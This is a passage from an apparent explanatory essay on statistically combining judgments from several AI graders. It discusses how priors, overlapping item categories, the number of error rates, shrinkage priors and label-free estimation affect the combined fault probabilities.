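In his third example, one expert sees twice as many marbles as the other, but nobody knows which one. The best response is usually to adopt the report further from the prior, because a stronger opinion suggests more evidence. For example, reports of 0.4 and 0.8 give 0.80, but reports of 0.5 and 0.6 give 0.56, a value between the two.

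These experts never misread their evidence, and any two who saw the same marbles would agree. AI graders usually read the same output and disagree anyway, so at least one of them has probably misjudged it. An extreme probability may then reflect overconfidence rather than better evidence. It is therefore safer to combine AI graders using their error rates against human labels than to use a rule that favours the most extreme probability.

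### What the model requires

The evaluator has to supply a prior, and the result can depend heavily on it. In the first example, where only grader 1 flags an output for harmful medical advice, the probability of a fault is 0.49 with a prior of 0.2, but 0.17 with a prior of 0.05 and 0.79 with a prior of 0.5. Error rates from a test set with many faults may still be usable in deployment, but the share of faults in that test set can't be used as the prior there.

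Overlapping categories make the prior harder to set. Dawid and colleagues describe an insurance broker who knows that 11% of 42-year-olds and 18% of travelling salesmen have a motor accident each year, but has no figure for 42-year-old travelling salesmen. The two known rates do not determine the rate for people in both groups. Similarly, an evaluator who knows the fault rates for coding items and for medical items cannot work out from them the rate for items that carry both tags.

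The number of error rates also grows quickly. A yes/no fault needs two rates per grader, but the joint model of V, M and N needs six. If an output can have any combination of seven faults, the joint model has 128 possible states, so the evaluator has to assume that most faults and errors are unrelated. Adding graders creates a similar problem, as Weatherson notes that the number of figures needed to describe how experts' evidence is related roughly doubles with each extra expert. The Ising model avoids this growth because it includes only relationships between pairs of graders, so it can miss errors that arise only when three or more interact.

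The evaluator can reduce the need for data by giving each error rate its own prior. Suppose a grader catches 80% of faults overall, and the evaluator gives this figure as much weight as 64 labelled faults. If the grader then catches 45 of 50 faults in one category, its estimated rate there is (0.8 × 64 + 45)/(64 + 50) = 0.84 instead of 0.90. This has the same effect as shrinking each category's weights towards a set shared by all categories.

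Estimation without human labels needs more data, although the data is cheaper. Balasubramanian and colleagues used 1,000 to 3,000 outputs per task. At that rate, ten separate categories would need 10,000 to 30,000 outputs, each judged by every grader. The evaluator would still need some human labels in each category, because the model can fit the graders' outputs well even when the graders share a mistake.
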